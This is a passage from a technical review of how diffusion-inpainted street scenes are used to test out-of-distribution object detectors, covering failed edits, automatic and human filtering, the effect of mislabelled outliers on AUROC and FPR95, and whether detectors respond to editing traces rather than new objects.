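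To exclude failed edits, Shang and colleagues discard images with fewer than 2,480 or more than 184,500 changed pixels (0.8% and 60% of a typical 640 × 480 image). They also discard images whose changes are too scattered. These limits suit a benchmark for edited photographs, where a large edit can be legitimate. But in an outlier test, an edit that changed half the street would be useless even if the sheep looked perfect. A rule against all changes outside the mask would be too strict, because it would also forbid the sheep's shadow.

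The annotation of an outlier should follow the object's outline rather than a difference map. In one problem case from PIXAR, a model replaced a black oven with a similar black oven, which changed very few pixels. Similarly, if a model painted a white sheep over a white van in a street scene, the map might mark only the sheep's face and legs. The map can also mark a repainted patch of asphalt that is still road. It is useful for finding changes elsewhere in the image.

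### Edits that should keep an object in its class

Testers sometimes edit known objects to find out whether a detector raises false alarms when familiar things appear in new weather, light or colours. These label-preserving edits don't change the correct answer, so the tester can reuse the original annotation. But if the edit distorts a pedestrian beyond recognition, the test counts a false alarm when the detector correctly flags it as unknown.

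De Jorge and colleagues inpainted known objects to stop detectors from flagging everything synthetic. These objects carry a similar risk. If a prompt for a bus produces a shapeless block with windows, the object should no longer be labelled "bus".

*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) automates label-preserving edits. One model writes a caption for a photograph, such as "a yellow bird on a twig". A language model picks details that can change without affecting the correct answer and rewrites the caption, for example by making the bird blue. ControlNet, an addition to Stable Diffusion that accepts extra inputs, then generates an image from the new caption and the edges in the original photograph. Unlike inpainting, this replaces every pixel, and only the edges keep the objects in place.

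To find out whether the images still matched their labels, Baresi and colleagues asked five people about each one and discarded the question unless at least four agreed. In a random sample of 300 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, only one no longer matched its label. They then took 100 images that the image classifier ResNet18 had got wrong, and people judged that only 82.7% of these still matched their labels.

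These two results are hard to reconcile. ResNet18 misclassified 53.3% of the edited images. If 17.3% of those errors were on images that no longer matched their labels, then at least 0.533 × 0.173 = 9.2% of all the edited images had this problem. A random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 such images, but it contained only one. Baresi and colleagues used two types of question, so people may have applied different standards to the two samples. Until someone explains the difference, a tester should not assume that only one edit in 300 fails.

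Some difference between the samples would be normal, because bad edits are more common among the apparent errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 edited images no longer match their labels, and a classifier gets 5% of the remaining 990 wrong. It makes about 50 real errors, and the 10 bad images can add as many as 10 false ones, a sixth of the total. If the classifier got only 1% of the valid images wrong, half of its apparent errors could be false. Testers therefore need to check apparent errors more carefully when a model is more accurate.

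Baresi and colleagues also edited scenes from SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset, and asked people whether the main objects were still there.

| What should remain | Images with enough agreement | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| road | 93 | 92 (98.9%) |
| vehicles | 24 | 24 (100%) |
| pedestrians | 13 | 11 (84.6%) |

Thirteen images are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the two lost pedestrians are still a concern. Pedestrians are often small, and a generator can easily redraw their thin limbs as something else. The segmentation model under test also made many more errors on pedestrians in the edited scenes. Some of these apparent errors may have been correct, because the pedestrian was no longer there.

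The model's accuracy changed most on pavements, falling from 97% of pixels classified correctly in the original scenes to 38% in the edited ones. Baresi and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the model, but they did not ask people whether the edited scenes still showed pavements. The outline of a kerb can fit a pavement, a verge or another lane, so ControlNet may have painted something else where the pavement had been.

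Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, studied how the strength of a change affects the class. They generated images of 100 ImageNet classes from scratch and applied 14 kinds of change, among them snow, fog and a cartoon style. For each class and change they trained an adapter, a small set of additions to the weights of the diffusion model:

new weights = original weights + s · adapter

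The factor s works much like σ in *Dream-Box*. People could clearly see the intended change in 24% of images at s = 1 and 84% at s = 2.5, but strong changes are also more likely to destroy the object. The group's instructions for annotators include a ladybird without black dots, which only partly belongs to its class, and a supposed hammerhead shark with none of a hammerhead's features.

When people checked 300 images from the finished benchmark, three did not show the right class. This 1% rate was measured after a strict automatic filter, which left 192,168 of the 420,000 generated images. On a labelled sample, the filter removed 88% of the images that had lost their class and 12% of those that had not. If these rates held for the whole collection, roughly 7% of the images would have lost their class before filtering. This estimate is rough, since it relies on three bad images and on a sample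 with only snow and cartoon changes.

An edit can also keep the object but give the image a second valid label. Dünkel and colleagues saw classifiers fail abruptly at a certain strength of the cartoon style and suggest that the models may have predicted "comic book", an ImageNet class. That is a fairly reasonable label for a drawing of a fox. A street scene can have the same problem if an edit paints a pedestrian onto a billboard.

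An object often loses its class gradually. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines how far people think an object can change and still keep its name. The researchers gave invented names to 90 objects, some familiar and some completely new, and altered them in up to 20 steps, using Google's Gemini image models for the more complex changes. Thirty people then saw the original and an altered version and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same name.

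When the editor removed parts or deformed the shape, the average rating fell below 3 by the tenth step. People were more tolerant of changes to colour, texture or background. By the last step, they also rated familiar objects about two points higher than completely new ones. This suggests that a car can change more than the averages indicate and still be a car, and that edits to weather or paint are safer than edits to shape.

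Tür and colleagues also inspected 100 random pairs of images with complex changes, after an automatic check had rejected many failed edits, and judged 18 to be noisy or undesirable. These 18 pairs show how often an edit can still differ from the request. They don't necessarily show objects that lost their class, because the edits were supposed to alter the objects.

| Study | Images checked | Faulty | What counted as a fault |
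|---|---|---|---|
| Baresi and colleagues | 300 random images | 1 | the label no longer fits |
| Dünkel and colleagues | 300 images, after filtering | 3 | the class is no longer recognisable |
| Tür and colleagues | 100 pairs, after automatic checks | 18 | the edit is noisy or undesirable |

The rates measure things that are too different to average or rank. None comes from inpainted street photographs, so a tester would have to check a sample of their own edits.

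A tester can protect a known object, such as a car, by masking and repainting only its surroundings. Pasting the car's original pixels back then keeps those pixels exactly as the camera recorded them. But the model can continue the car into the masked area as if its shape were unfinished, for example by lengthening the bonnet. The car would then have the wrong shape, and its old outline would leave out the added part, even though all the original pixels were intact. Checking only the protected pixels would miss this, so the tester also has to check the area just outside the outline.

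## How failed edits are caught, and what the missed ones do to the scores

Most pipelines check each edit automatically, and some groups also review the images by hand. The simplest checks test only whether the requested object is present. Stricter ones also test whether the object it was supposed to replace is still there.

### Searching for the requested object

De Jorge and colleagues reject an edit if Grounded-SAM, prompted with the name of the requested object, detects nothing in the crop. This removes edits where the inpainting model painted only road, as well as some very unrealistic objects.

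The check is less reliable when the prompt asks for a penguin and the model paints another car instead. Grounding DINO, the part of Grounded-SAM that finds objects, scores how well each region matches the text and returns the boxes above a threshold. If "penguin" is the only word in the query, the detector doesn't check whether "car" would match better, so a large, clear car in the middle of a small crop may pass as a penguin.

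This weakness matters less for de Jorge and colleagues, who paint on free road, than for a tester who replaces cars.

### Comparing the new object with the old one

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?*, present SyncOOD, a pipeline that replaces known objects to make training data for OOD detectors. They ask GPT-4 for things that resemble a known class in size and use but do not belong to it. Their example answer for "person" includes mannequins, scarecrows and puppets. Stable Diffusion paints one of these into the old object's box. SAM then outlines the object it finds in a slightly enlarged box, which gives a new, tighter box.

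The program keeps the edit only if it meets two conditions:

IoU(new box, old box) > γ

ε_low < similarity(new object, old object) < ε_up

The IoU condition removes new objects that differ greatly from the old one in size or position. For the similarity condition, an existing object detector converts both objects into lists of numbers called features, and the program computes their cosine similarity. Liu and colleagues found that edits with a similarity above 0.9 were often blurred or had failed. At very low similarities, the model had painted lettering or something unnatural.

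The IoU condition can reject a good replacement and keep a failed one. A regenerated car easily meets the condition because it tends to fill the same box as the old car. If the threshold γ were 0.5, a new car that fills 90% of the box would pass, but a sheep of natural size that fills 40% would not.

The upper similarity limit may catch a near-copy of the old car, but a car of another colour or model will be less similar and can fall within the accepted range. Liu and colleagues chose that range to keep objects that a detector would easily confuse with the original. They also found that small changes to the background can noticeably alter an object's features, so an edit that spills into the street could lower a regenerated car's similarity enough for it to pass. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that neither a presence check nor this filter catches regenerated objects.

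### Searching for both names

When Ilyas and colleagues search a crop with Grounding DINO for "penguin . car", the two names compete for whatever is there. The answer determines what happens next:

- **"Penguin":** the program labels the object as an outlier and replaces the old box with a tight box around the penguin.
- **"Car":** the program restores the original photograph in that region and keeps the label "car".
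- **No detection:** the program deletes the box.

Restoring the photograph is safer than keeping the painted car and relabelling it, because the original annotation then fits exactly.

Deleting the box is riskier. Ilyas and colleagues describe restoring the photograph only for regenerated objects, so a region without a detection apparently stays repainted but has no label. This is harmless if the region shows only road. But if it shows a strange object that Grounding DINO failed to detect, a test would count a correct detection of that unlabelled object as a false alarm. For a test set, it is better to also restore the photograph when nothing is detected, or to reject the whole image as de Jorge and colleagues do.

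The query also names only one known class. If the model paints a pedestrian in place of the car, Grounding DINO may return nothing, which leaves the pedestrian unlabelled. On free road there is no old object to name, but the model may still paint a car there. A tester could instead name every known class and count only boxes that lie mostly inside the mask, so that neighbouring cars do not affect the result. This would still be unreliable for close lookalikes, since many recognisers would struggle to tell a mannequin from a person when given the query "mannequin . person".

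### How annotation errors affect training

Ilyas and colleagues trained detectors with and without these corrections and tested them on real photographs. They used the same test annotations each time, so a lower score means the detector itself was worse. Errors in a test set, by contrast, make the score wrong without changing the detector.

| Correction to the training data | Measured on | AP without it | AP with it |
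|---|---|---|---|
| tight boxes instead of the old boxes | road obstacles | 1.3% | 46.9% |
| tight boxes instead of the old boxes | Lost and Found | 1.9% | 29.3% |
| restoring regenerated cars | ordinary cars | 51.0% | 54.7% |
| labelling 2,741 outliers that had no label | RoadAnomaly | 20.0% | 26.0% |

The old boxes reduced AP on outliers to almost zero but changed AP on known classes by less than one point. Oversized boxes fail most IoU thresholds even when they contain the object, so an AP of 1.3% does not mean that the detector missed nearly every obstacle.

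The 2,741 outliers in the last row belong to 20 of the 90 object names. When the group removed these outliers from the scenes entirely, the AP on RoadAnomaly was 25.8%, almost as high as with all of them labelled. Leaving outliers unlabelled did far more harm than removing them, because it trained the detector to treat unfamiliar objects as background. The number of outliers also mattered less than their annotations. With a quarter of the edited images, the AP on road obstacles was 46.4%, compared with 48.7% for the full set.

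The effects in SyncOOD were smaller. With Pascal VOC as the known data and photographs of everyday scenes from COCO as outliers, the finished method accepted 36.4% of outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID objects. This rose to 39.6% without the tighter boxes and to 39.3% without the similarity filter. The difference from Ilyas and colleagues' results is plausible because SyncOOD trains only a small classifier that rates boxes from an existing detector. Loose boxes give this classifier poorer examples, but they cannot make the detector draw loose boxes.

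### How many good edits a check rejects

Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, measured how well several detectors can check edits. Their dataset, COinCO, contains COCO photographs in which Stable Diffusion replaced one object with an object from a randomly chosen COCO class. COinCO is meant for studying whether objects suit their surroundings, not for testing OOD detectors, but its edits need the same kind of check.

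People looked at 1,000 edits and recorded whether each contained the requested object. These judgments were then compared with the results of four detectors.

| Detector | Accepted edits that were good | Good edits that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 38.7% |
| YOLOv11x | 94.8% | 50.9% |
| YOLOv8x | 93.8% | 67.9% |
| MMDet | 86.9% | 58.5% |

Grounding DINO accepted the fewest failed edits, but it would have discarded 61 of every 100 good ones. Yang and colleagues chose YOLOv8x, which would have discarded 32. If YOLOv8x did not find the requested object inside the mask, they inpainted the region again, for up to three attempts in total, and dropped the image if every attempt failed. This left 97,722 images. Many of the wrongly accepted edits contained the requested object, but it was badly painted.

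Ilyas and colleagues may lose fewer good edits because they run Grounding DINO only on a crop, though the number also depends on the confidence threshold. Without a similar comparison with human judgments, we can't know how many good edits their check rejects.

The version of YOLOv8x in this comparison can detect only COCO's 80 classes. That is enough for COinCO, which uses no others, but not for outlier tests in general, because the detector could not confirm that an edit had produced an armadillo, for example.

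Edits made with newer inpainting models still need checking. Yang and colleagues found that FLUX and Qwen-Image tend to produce objects that suit the scene rather than out-of-place ones, and give less precise control over the region. This tendency would affect edits such as adding a penguin to a road.

### Human curation

Mütze and colleagues checked the WordNet mixtures by hand. This suits objects that have no name, because people can judge an edit without naming the object in it.

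*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) describes NINCO, a test set of 5,879 real photographs that contain no object from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, the standard version of ImageNet. The three researchers inspected every image themselves. Because no one can keep 1,000 classes in mind, they displayed a classifier's five best guesses beside each image. They removed an image if an object from one of those classes was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the intended outlier was not visible.

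They argue that a clean and difficult test set is impossible without manual checks, because an automatic filter would have to solve the same problem as the detectors being tested. The argument is weaker for edited scenes, because the program has the old class and the requested object as inputs and the detector under test has neither. It still holds for hybrids and for objects without a common name.

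| Check | Empty region | Regenerated car | Hybrid of car and penguin | Damage elsewhere in the street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search for "penguin" | usually caught | may pass | may pass | missed |
| overlap and similarity with the old car | partly caught | usually passes | usually passes | missed |
| search for "penguin . car" | usually caught | usually caught | depends on the stronger resemblance | missed |
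| people | caught | caught | caught, if they agree on a rule | caught only if they compare both images |

These entries follow from how the checks work, not from measured rates. No check in the table corrects an old box that is too large unless someone also draws a new box.

### What 110 regenerated cars do to the scores

In a hypothetical test set, 1,000 objects are labelled as outliers, but 110 of them are regenerated cars, matching the 11% that Ilyas and colleagues caught. The known objects are ordinary cars, and the detector scores the regenerated cars just like them. The detector is otherwise perfect, so the 890 real outliers all score higher than every car.

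**AUROC** averages over the two kinds of labelled outlier. A real outlier always scores higher than a random ordinary car, while a regenerated car does so with a probability of 0.5, because both cars' scores come from the same distribution:

AUROC = 0.89 · 1 + 0.11 · 0.5 = 0.945

With correct labels it would be 1.

**FPR95** is measured at the threshold where the detector flags 95% of the labelled outliers, here 950 of 1,000. Only 890 of them are real, so the threshold has to drop until the detector also flags 60 of the 110 regenerated cars, or 54.5%. Ordinary cars have the same scores as the regenerated ones, so the detector flags 54.5% of them too, and FPR95 rises from 0 to about 55%.

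**FPR95** is measured at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of ordinary cars. At that threshold it also accepts 95% of the regenerated cars, or 104.5 on average, but none of the real outliers. The regenerated cars are counted among the 1,000 labelled outliers, so FPR95 rises from 0 to about 10.45%.

If r is the share of labelled outliers that are really regenerated cars, then

AUROC = 1 − r/2

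FPR95 at 95% outlier recall = 1 − 0.05/r, or 0 if r is at most 0.05

FPR95 at 95% ID acceptance = 0.95 · r

| Regenerated share | AUROC | FPR95 at 95% outlier recall | FPR95 at 95% ID acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.988 | 0% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 0.975 | 0% | 4.8% |
| 11% | 0.945 | 55% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.900 | 75% | 19% |

FPR95 is measured at 95% outlier recall, so a detector can miss 5% of the labelled outliers without penalty. If regenerated cars make up no more than 5% of those outliers, a perfect detector can leave them all unflagged and keep its FPR95 at 0. Above that share, its FPR95 rises abruptly. Even an imperfect filter therefore helps a great deal. If it removed 88 of the 110 regenerated cars and kept every real outlier, the remaining 22 would make up 2.4% of the labelled outliers, and the perfect detector's FPR95 would return to 0.

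A box detector that labelled every object correctly would still have a recall of 89% for unknown objects and a normalised open-set error, as defined by Montoya and colleagues, of 11%. It would appear to mistake some outliers for known classes.

Such errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose detector A flags all 890 real outliers and correctly flags none of the 110 regenerated cars. Detector B flags only 860 of the real outliers, but it also flags 55 of the regenerated cars because their paintwork is slightly distorted. The measured recall is 89.0% for A and 91.5% for B, so B ranks higher even though A is the better detector.

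### Known objects in real test sets

Test sets of real photographs contain the same kind of error. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of 12 outlier sets used with ImageNet-1k and found known objects in 2.5% to 59.5% of the images, depending on the set.

| Outlier set | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
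| Textures | 25.6% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Places | 59.5% |

Some of these images came from categories that overlap with a known class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet-1k. Others contained a known object by chance, such as a plane in a picture of the sky. An unfiltered set with 11% regenerated cars would have a smaller share of such errors than most of the 12 sets.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the faulty images, the scores improved greatly. On Species, the share of supposed outliers that one detector accepted fell by 25.6 percentage points with a simple method that uses the classifier's highest class probability, and by 33.2 points with a method that compares the image's features with those of known classes. The faulty images had also hidden part of the difference between the methods. More than 85% of a strong detector's apparent mistakes on Species were images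 that contained a known object.

The researchers also found the same reversed ranking in a real photograph of a flying fox. A strong classifier recognised oranges in the background, which are a known class, and the test counted this as a mistake. A weaker classifier wrongly identified a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the test counted its response as correct.

Montoya and colleagues found similar errors in the standard benchmark for box detectors. Its outlier photographs, which come from COCO and OpenImages, contained people, parts of people and dining tables. Many of the tables had no label because the annotators had labelled only the cutlery, glasses and food on them. The group automatically removed images with labelled known objects, then inspected the rest one by one.

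The photographs used for the known classes can also include images that don't belong to any of them. According to *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a reannotation of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images found 2,597, or 5.2%, that fit none of the 1,000 classes. A detector that flags one of these images is right, but the flag counts as a false alarm. Edited street scenes can have the same problem if the original photographs already contained unusual objects that nobody labelled.

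### What the filters throw away

A filter that keeps only objects that a recogniser can identify tends to remove the strangest outliers. Ilyas and colleagues' list of objects includes both "elephant" and "bloated plastic bag". Plastic bags are much more likely than elephants to turn up on a road, but Grounding DINO will probably reject more good edits of them, because a plastic bag can take almost any shape and an elephant's shape is distinctive.

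Repeated attempts reduce this imbalance but do not remove it. Suppose the inpainting model always succeeds, and the recogniser identifies 90% of the elephants but only 30% of the bags. After one attempt, the dataset has three times as many elephants as bags. With up to three independent attempts, as in COinCO, 99.9% of the elephant edits and 65.7% of the bag edits pass. The bags that pass are still the ones that look most like typical bags.

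The two-name query can also remove outliers that resemble a known class. If a large crate looks enough like a van for Grounding DINO to label it a car, the program restores the original photograph. Montoya and colleagues found that detectors locate such lookalikes more easily than very different objects but mistake them for known classes more often. A test without them may therefore make a detector seem less prone to this mistake than it is.

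Grounding DINO has a particular advantage if it is both the filter and one of the detectors under test. Suppose detectors A and B each find 800 of 1,000 edited objects, and their successes are independent. A is also used as the filter, where its task is easier because it searches small crops for named objects. It accepts 850 objects, including all 800 that it finds in the test. On the filtered set, A finds 800 of 850, or 94%, while B finds about 680, still 80%. A therefore appears much better than B, although both found 80% of the original set.

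The advantage may be smaller in practice, because searching a crop for a named object is different from searching a whole street. De Jorge and colleagues tested Grounded-SAM on Cityscapes scenes with six added classes of animals, whose outlines the model itself had drawn. Its mean IoU was 41.1% over all 25 classes, compared with 42.0% over the 19 original classes in unedited scenes. If its results on those 19 classes did not change, its mean IoU on the animals was about 38%. However, the model had to name every class in this test, so the result does not measure the advantage in a test where it only has to find unknown objects.

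Mütze and colleagues avoided the problem when they tested Grounding DINO, because people had removed the failed edits. Ilyas and colleagues used Grounding DINO to filter their training data, but they tested their detectors on real photographs, so the filter could not affect which objects were tested.

A tester who needs an automatic filter should choose a recogniser unrelated to the detectors under test and have people inspect a random sample of the rejected edits. If 60 of 200 sampled edits are good, about 30% of all the rejections were mistakes. The tester can then label those 60 by hand and report the detectors' scores on them separately. If the detectors score much lower on these than on the accepted edits, the filter has made the test easier.

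## Whether detectors react to the new object or to traces of editing

A detector could flag a sheep painted into a street scene either because the sheep belongs to no known class or because a diffusion model made it. In the extreme case, a detector would flag every region that a diffusion model had painted, whatever the region showed. This detector would have an AUROC of 100% on scenes where the sheep is the only painted region, but it would miss a real sheep.

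To find out whether a detector reacts to the new object or to traces of editing, a tester can edit a scene without adding an object, or add an object that the detector should recognise.

### Edits without an object

Mütze and colleagues noticed that Grounding DINO found their inpainted objects rather easily, and they wanted to rule out that it was reacting to traces of the editing. They took street scenes from Lost and Found, replaced the real object with various object-free fillings, and prompted the detector to look for an "object on the street".

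| Edit | What a detector could react to | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| white oval | sharp edge, uniform colour | 175 of 179 |
| grey oval | sharp edge, uniform colour | 162 of 179 |
| patch of road copied from elsewhere in the scene | sharp edge | 1 of 16 |
| inpainted region in which no object appeared | texture and edges left by the diffusion model | 0 of 21 |

With the same prompt, Grounding DINO found 162 of the 179 real objects, so a blank grey oval was as easy to find as a real obstacle. But the ovals were made without a diffusion model, and a white disc on a road is arguably an object, so this result shows only that a plain shape that stands out from the road is enough for a detection.

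The copied patches have equally sharp edges but contain ordinary asphalt, and Grounding DINO flagged only one of the 16. A seam alone therefore rarely triggered a detection. However, because the patches consist of camera pixels, they don't test whether the detector reacts to the texture that a diffusion model leaves.

Only the empty inpainted regions test whether detectors react to inpainted texture. These regions came from failed edits, in which the model removed the original object and painted background. Mütze and colleagues conclude from the four results that the content of an edit matters and that inpainted objects are a reasonable challenge for open-vocabulary detectors.

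The last two samples are small because the group made the patches by hand and had few failed edits at that stage. If Grounding DINO detected 13% of all empty regions, a sample of 21 would contain no detections about one time in 20. If the true detection rate for copied patches were 26%, a sample of 16 would contain at most one detection about as often. The failed edits are also an easy case because the inpainting model had matched the road well enough for people to see no object, whereas a painted sheep may differ from the photograph in sharpness or brightness as well as in content.

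Mütze and colleagues noticed that inpainted objects were often brighter than the rest of the scene. In the masked area, they replaced every pixel whose mean brightness was above 200 (on a scale from 0 to 255) with the average colour of the surroundings. The detector's confidence mostly stayed about the same or rose in the examples they looked at, but they did not measure this over a whole dataset.

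These results may not hold for a detector that scores pixels. Grounding DINO compares regions with a text prompt, and a slightly blurred piece of road does not look like an "object on the street". Many anomaly scorers instead measure how uncertain a segmentation model, or segmenter, is about each pixel. A common measure is the entropy of the class probabilities p:

entropy = −Σ p · ln p

When the anomaly score is entropy, a trace of editing can raise it even where no new object appears. Suppose a segmenter gives a pixel a 99% probability of being road and 1% of being pavement. The entropy is 0.056. If a trace of editing shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the entropy rises to 0.325, almost six times as high, although the segmenter still labels the pixel "road". AUROC and AUPRC depend on how pixels rank by score, so even small increases can affect them.

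### Edits that add a familiar object

An inpainted car is a better control for such scorers. It goes through the same cropping, painting and pasting as an inpainted sheep, so it should carry similar editing traces, but it belongs to a known class. If a detector reacts to the traces, it should flag both the car and the sheep.

Loiseau and colleagues inpainted cars into Cityscapes scenes and compared how segmenters responded to these cars, to real cars and to inpainted outliers. The responses to inpainted cars were close to those for real cars and far from those for outliers. The segmenters were trained only on unedited Cityscapes images, so they could not have learned to associate traces of editing with outliers.

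This is good evidence that editing traces alone do not make these segmenters uncertain, but it does not rule out a smaller effect on the outliers. Cars are among the most common objects in street data, and a segmenter may recognise one so confidently that a little blur makes no difference. The same blur on a sheep, which already resembles no class very well, might raise the score further. Repeating the experiment with a rarer known class, such as trains, would be a harder test.

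Testers who replace cars can use some failed edits as controls. When the inpainting model paints another car instead of a sheep, they can put the edited image in a separate set labelled "car" and compare it with the original photograph, which shows a real car in the same place.

De Jorge and colleagues instead put inpainted objects from six known classes (riders, bicycles, motorcycles, buses, people and cars) into the test sets themselves. This exposes a detector that reacts to editing more clearly in AUPRC than in AUROC. Suppose their pipeline draws all 31 classes, 25 new and six known, equally often and paints them at similar sizes. A detector that flags everything synthetic, and nothing else, would then have a precision of 25/31, or 81%, and about the same AUPRC. Its AUROC would barely fall, because the inpainted known objects are a tiny part of the ordinary scene. If they covered 0.2%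 of the ordinary pixels, the AUROC would still be 99.9%.

Under the same assumptions, Mask2Anomaly's AUPRC of 93.9% on the edited Cityscapes scenes is too high for a detector that flags everything synthetic. Separate scores for the six known classes would show this more directly, but the paper does not report them.

### Putting the same object back

A still closer comparison keeps the individual object the same. In *MObI*, Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used their model to repaint 372 cars and pedestrians from nuScenes, a driving dataset with camera and lidar data. The model repainted each object in its original place, using a picture of the same object from a different moment as a reference. The researchers then ran BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar data and had not been trained on any of these synthetic objects.

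| Measure | Cars, original → repainted | Pedestrians, original → repainted |
|---|---|---|
| AP over the edited scenes | 0.885 → 0.878 | 0.873 → 0.863 |
| error in position | 0.145 → 0.299 m | 0.103 → 0.140 m |
| error in orientation | 1° → 9° | 26° → 43° |

The detector's confidence in the repainted objects it found was also modestly lower. AP fell very little, but it covers every car or pedestrian in a scene, and only one object per scene had changed. If one car in ten is repainted, a drop of 0.007 over all cars could mean a drop of roughly 0.07 for the repainted ones. Position and orientation errors were measured only on repainted objects, but they exclude any the detector missed.

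The lower confidence is the most relevant result for an outlier test, because many outlier scores rise as a detector's confidence in the known classes falls. Repainting a familiar car could therefore raise its outlier score slightly. The experiment does not show how much of the change comes from the image, since MObI also repaints the lidar data and has to infer the object's appearance from another viewpoint. The objects selected were also large and clearly visible, and the effect might be greater for small ones.

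BEVFusion is not an outlier detector, and MObI could not easily generate the missing outliers. When Buburuzan and colleagues gave MObI a picture of a horse, it generated a brown car.

### Traces in the rest of the image

An inpainting model can leave traces far from the sheep, because its autoencoder compresses and reconstructs the whole image. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, studied how much detectors of AI-generated images rely on these traces. They assembled 30,000 sets of images, 12,041 of them based on Cityscapes. Each set contains a real photograph, an inpainted version, and a copy of the inpainted version with the original pixels pasted back outside the mask.

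They also made variants to separate the painted content from the effect of the autoencoder, and tested them on a detector called Corvi2023.

| Image | Share flagged as fake |
|---|---|
| real photograph | 1% |
| real photograph after encoding and decoding, with nothing painted | 91% |
| inpainted image | 89% |
| inpainted image with the original pixels restored inside the mask | 88% |
| inpainted image with the original pixels restored outside the mask | 11% |
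| image inpainted with RePaint, which works on pixels without an autoencoder | 10% |

The detector reacted almost entirely to traces left by the autoencoder. Removing all the painted content changed the result by one percentage point, while restoring the background removed most of the detections. Encoding and decoding alone reproduced 97% of the change in the background's frequency spectrum. The autoencoder mainly loses fine, random detail, such as camera sensor noise, which the compressed latent can't store.

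*Order within Chaos* (2026) describes two further sources of traces: the inpainted content, which it assumes has too little fine detail, and the seam at the edge of the mask.

In an outlier test, the location of an editing trace matters as much as its strength. If a tester uses the inpainting model's complete output, the trace covers both the sheep and the road. A detector that scores each pixel cannot use the trace to tell them apart, although it might give ordinary road higher scores. A detector that scores whole images could easily use the trace to pick out the edited images if all the ordinary images in the test were unedited photographs.

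Pasting back the original pixels keeps the rest of the street unchanged but confines the trace of editing to the edited region. De Jorge and colleagues restore the photograph almost up to the sheep's outline, so the trace nearly coincides with the annotation, and a detector that reacted only to the trace would score well. The same detector would do badly in a pipeline that pastes a whole crop. If the crop measured 450 × 450 pixels and a zebra covered 50,000 of them, flagging the entire crop would give a precision of about 25%. Loiseau and colleagues refine the image with an extra pass, which makes the position of the trace less certain.

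Work on locating forgeries supports this distinction. *TGIF* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of about 75,000 images inpainted with Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and Adobe Firefly. On these images, established methods could locate an edit pasted into the original photograph but failed when the inpainting model had regenerated the whole image. Detectors of synthetic images could flag a regenerated image as fake but could not show which part was new. *TGIF2* (2026) adds edits made with FLUX.1 models and finds the same difference in some recent methods, which locate pasted edits reliably but struggle with fully regenerated images.

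The inpainted region can also carry a trace of its own. When Nebioglu and colleagues gave the detector Corvi2023 only that region, its accuracy was about 75%, whether or not they had restored the background. Blurring the boundary of the pasted region did not change their main result, so the detector had not been relying on that boundary. Adding artificial sensor noise to the image only partly hid the trace.

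None of these experiments used an outlier detector. The forgery detectors learned to find traces of editing, but there is little reason to expect a segmenter trained to recognise roads and cars to respond to missing sensor noise. A tester can easily check whether an outlier detector responds to such traces by encoding and decoding an unedited street photograph, then pasting a sheep-shaped piece of the result back onto the same stretch of road. The piece still shows the same road, so any rise in its anomaly score must come from the processing. Because the check needs no failed edits, it could use thousands of examples instead of the 21 empty regions of Mütze and colleagues.

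File formats can add another trace. Nebioglu and colleagues saved all their images with the same JPEG process so compression differences could not reveal which ones were edited. The same precaution makes sense for an outlier test.

### Training and testing on edited scenes

A detector is more likely to use traces of editing if it was trained on scenes in which the outliers were always the edited part. De Jorge and colleagues fine-tuned existing outlier detectors on Cityscapes scenes containing either objects cut out of COCO photographs or inpainted objects of the same classes. As expected, detectors fine-tuned on inpainted objects generally did best on the inpainted test sets.

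This could mean that the detectors had learned to recognise Stable Diffusion's edits. If so, the advantage of inpainted training images should largely disappear on a test set of pasted objects, such as Fishyscapes Static. Lost and Found provides real objects. The table gives results for Mask2Anomaly and for RPL, which adds an outlier module to a fixed segmenter. Each F1 score, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), is the highest over all thresholds.

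| Detector | Fine-tuned on | F1, pasted test objects | F1, inpainted test objects | F1, real test objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | nothing | 65.4% | 40.9% | 45.5% |
| Mask2Anomaly | pasted objects | 82.7% | 88.3% | 70.9% |
| Mask2Anomaly | inpainted objects | 82.0% | 89.1% | 76.5% |
| RPL | nothing | 21.0% | 22.7% | 5.4% |
| RPL | pasted objects | 83.8% | 82.1% | 58.0% |
| RPL | inpainted objects | 88.5% | 87.6% | 69.5% |

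Training on inpainted rather than pasted images raised RPL's F1 by 5.5 points on the inpainted test set and by 4.7 points on the pasted one. It raised Mask2Anomaly's F1 by 0.8 points on the inpainted set and lowered it by 0.7 points on the pasted one. The benefit of matching the training images to the test images is the difference between each detector's two changes, 0.8 points for RPL and 1.5 for Mask2Anomaly. Both detectors gained most on images of real objects, which contain no traces of editing.

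The test sets also contain different objects, so these differences only roughly estimate the advantage from a shared generator. Inpainted training images also did not help on every real test set. On the web photographs of SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, RPL's F1 fell from 73.4% with pasted training objects to 62.7% with inpainted ones. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that these photographs differ too much from Cityscapes for more realistic objects to help.

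Fine-tuning on pasted objects raised Mask2Anomaly's F1 on the inpainted set from 40.9% to 88.3%. The pasted objects come from real photographs, so this improvement cannot come from learning the traces of diffusion. The detector could still have learned a more general cue, such as a difference in noise or sharpness between the edited region and the rest of the picture. That cue would work for both kinds of edit, but it would not explain the improvement on Lost and Found.

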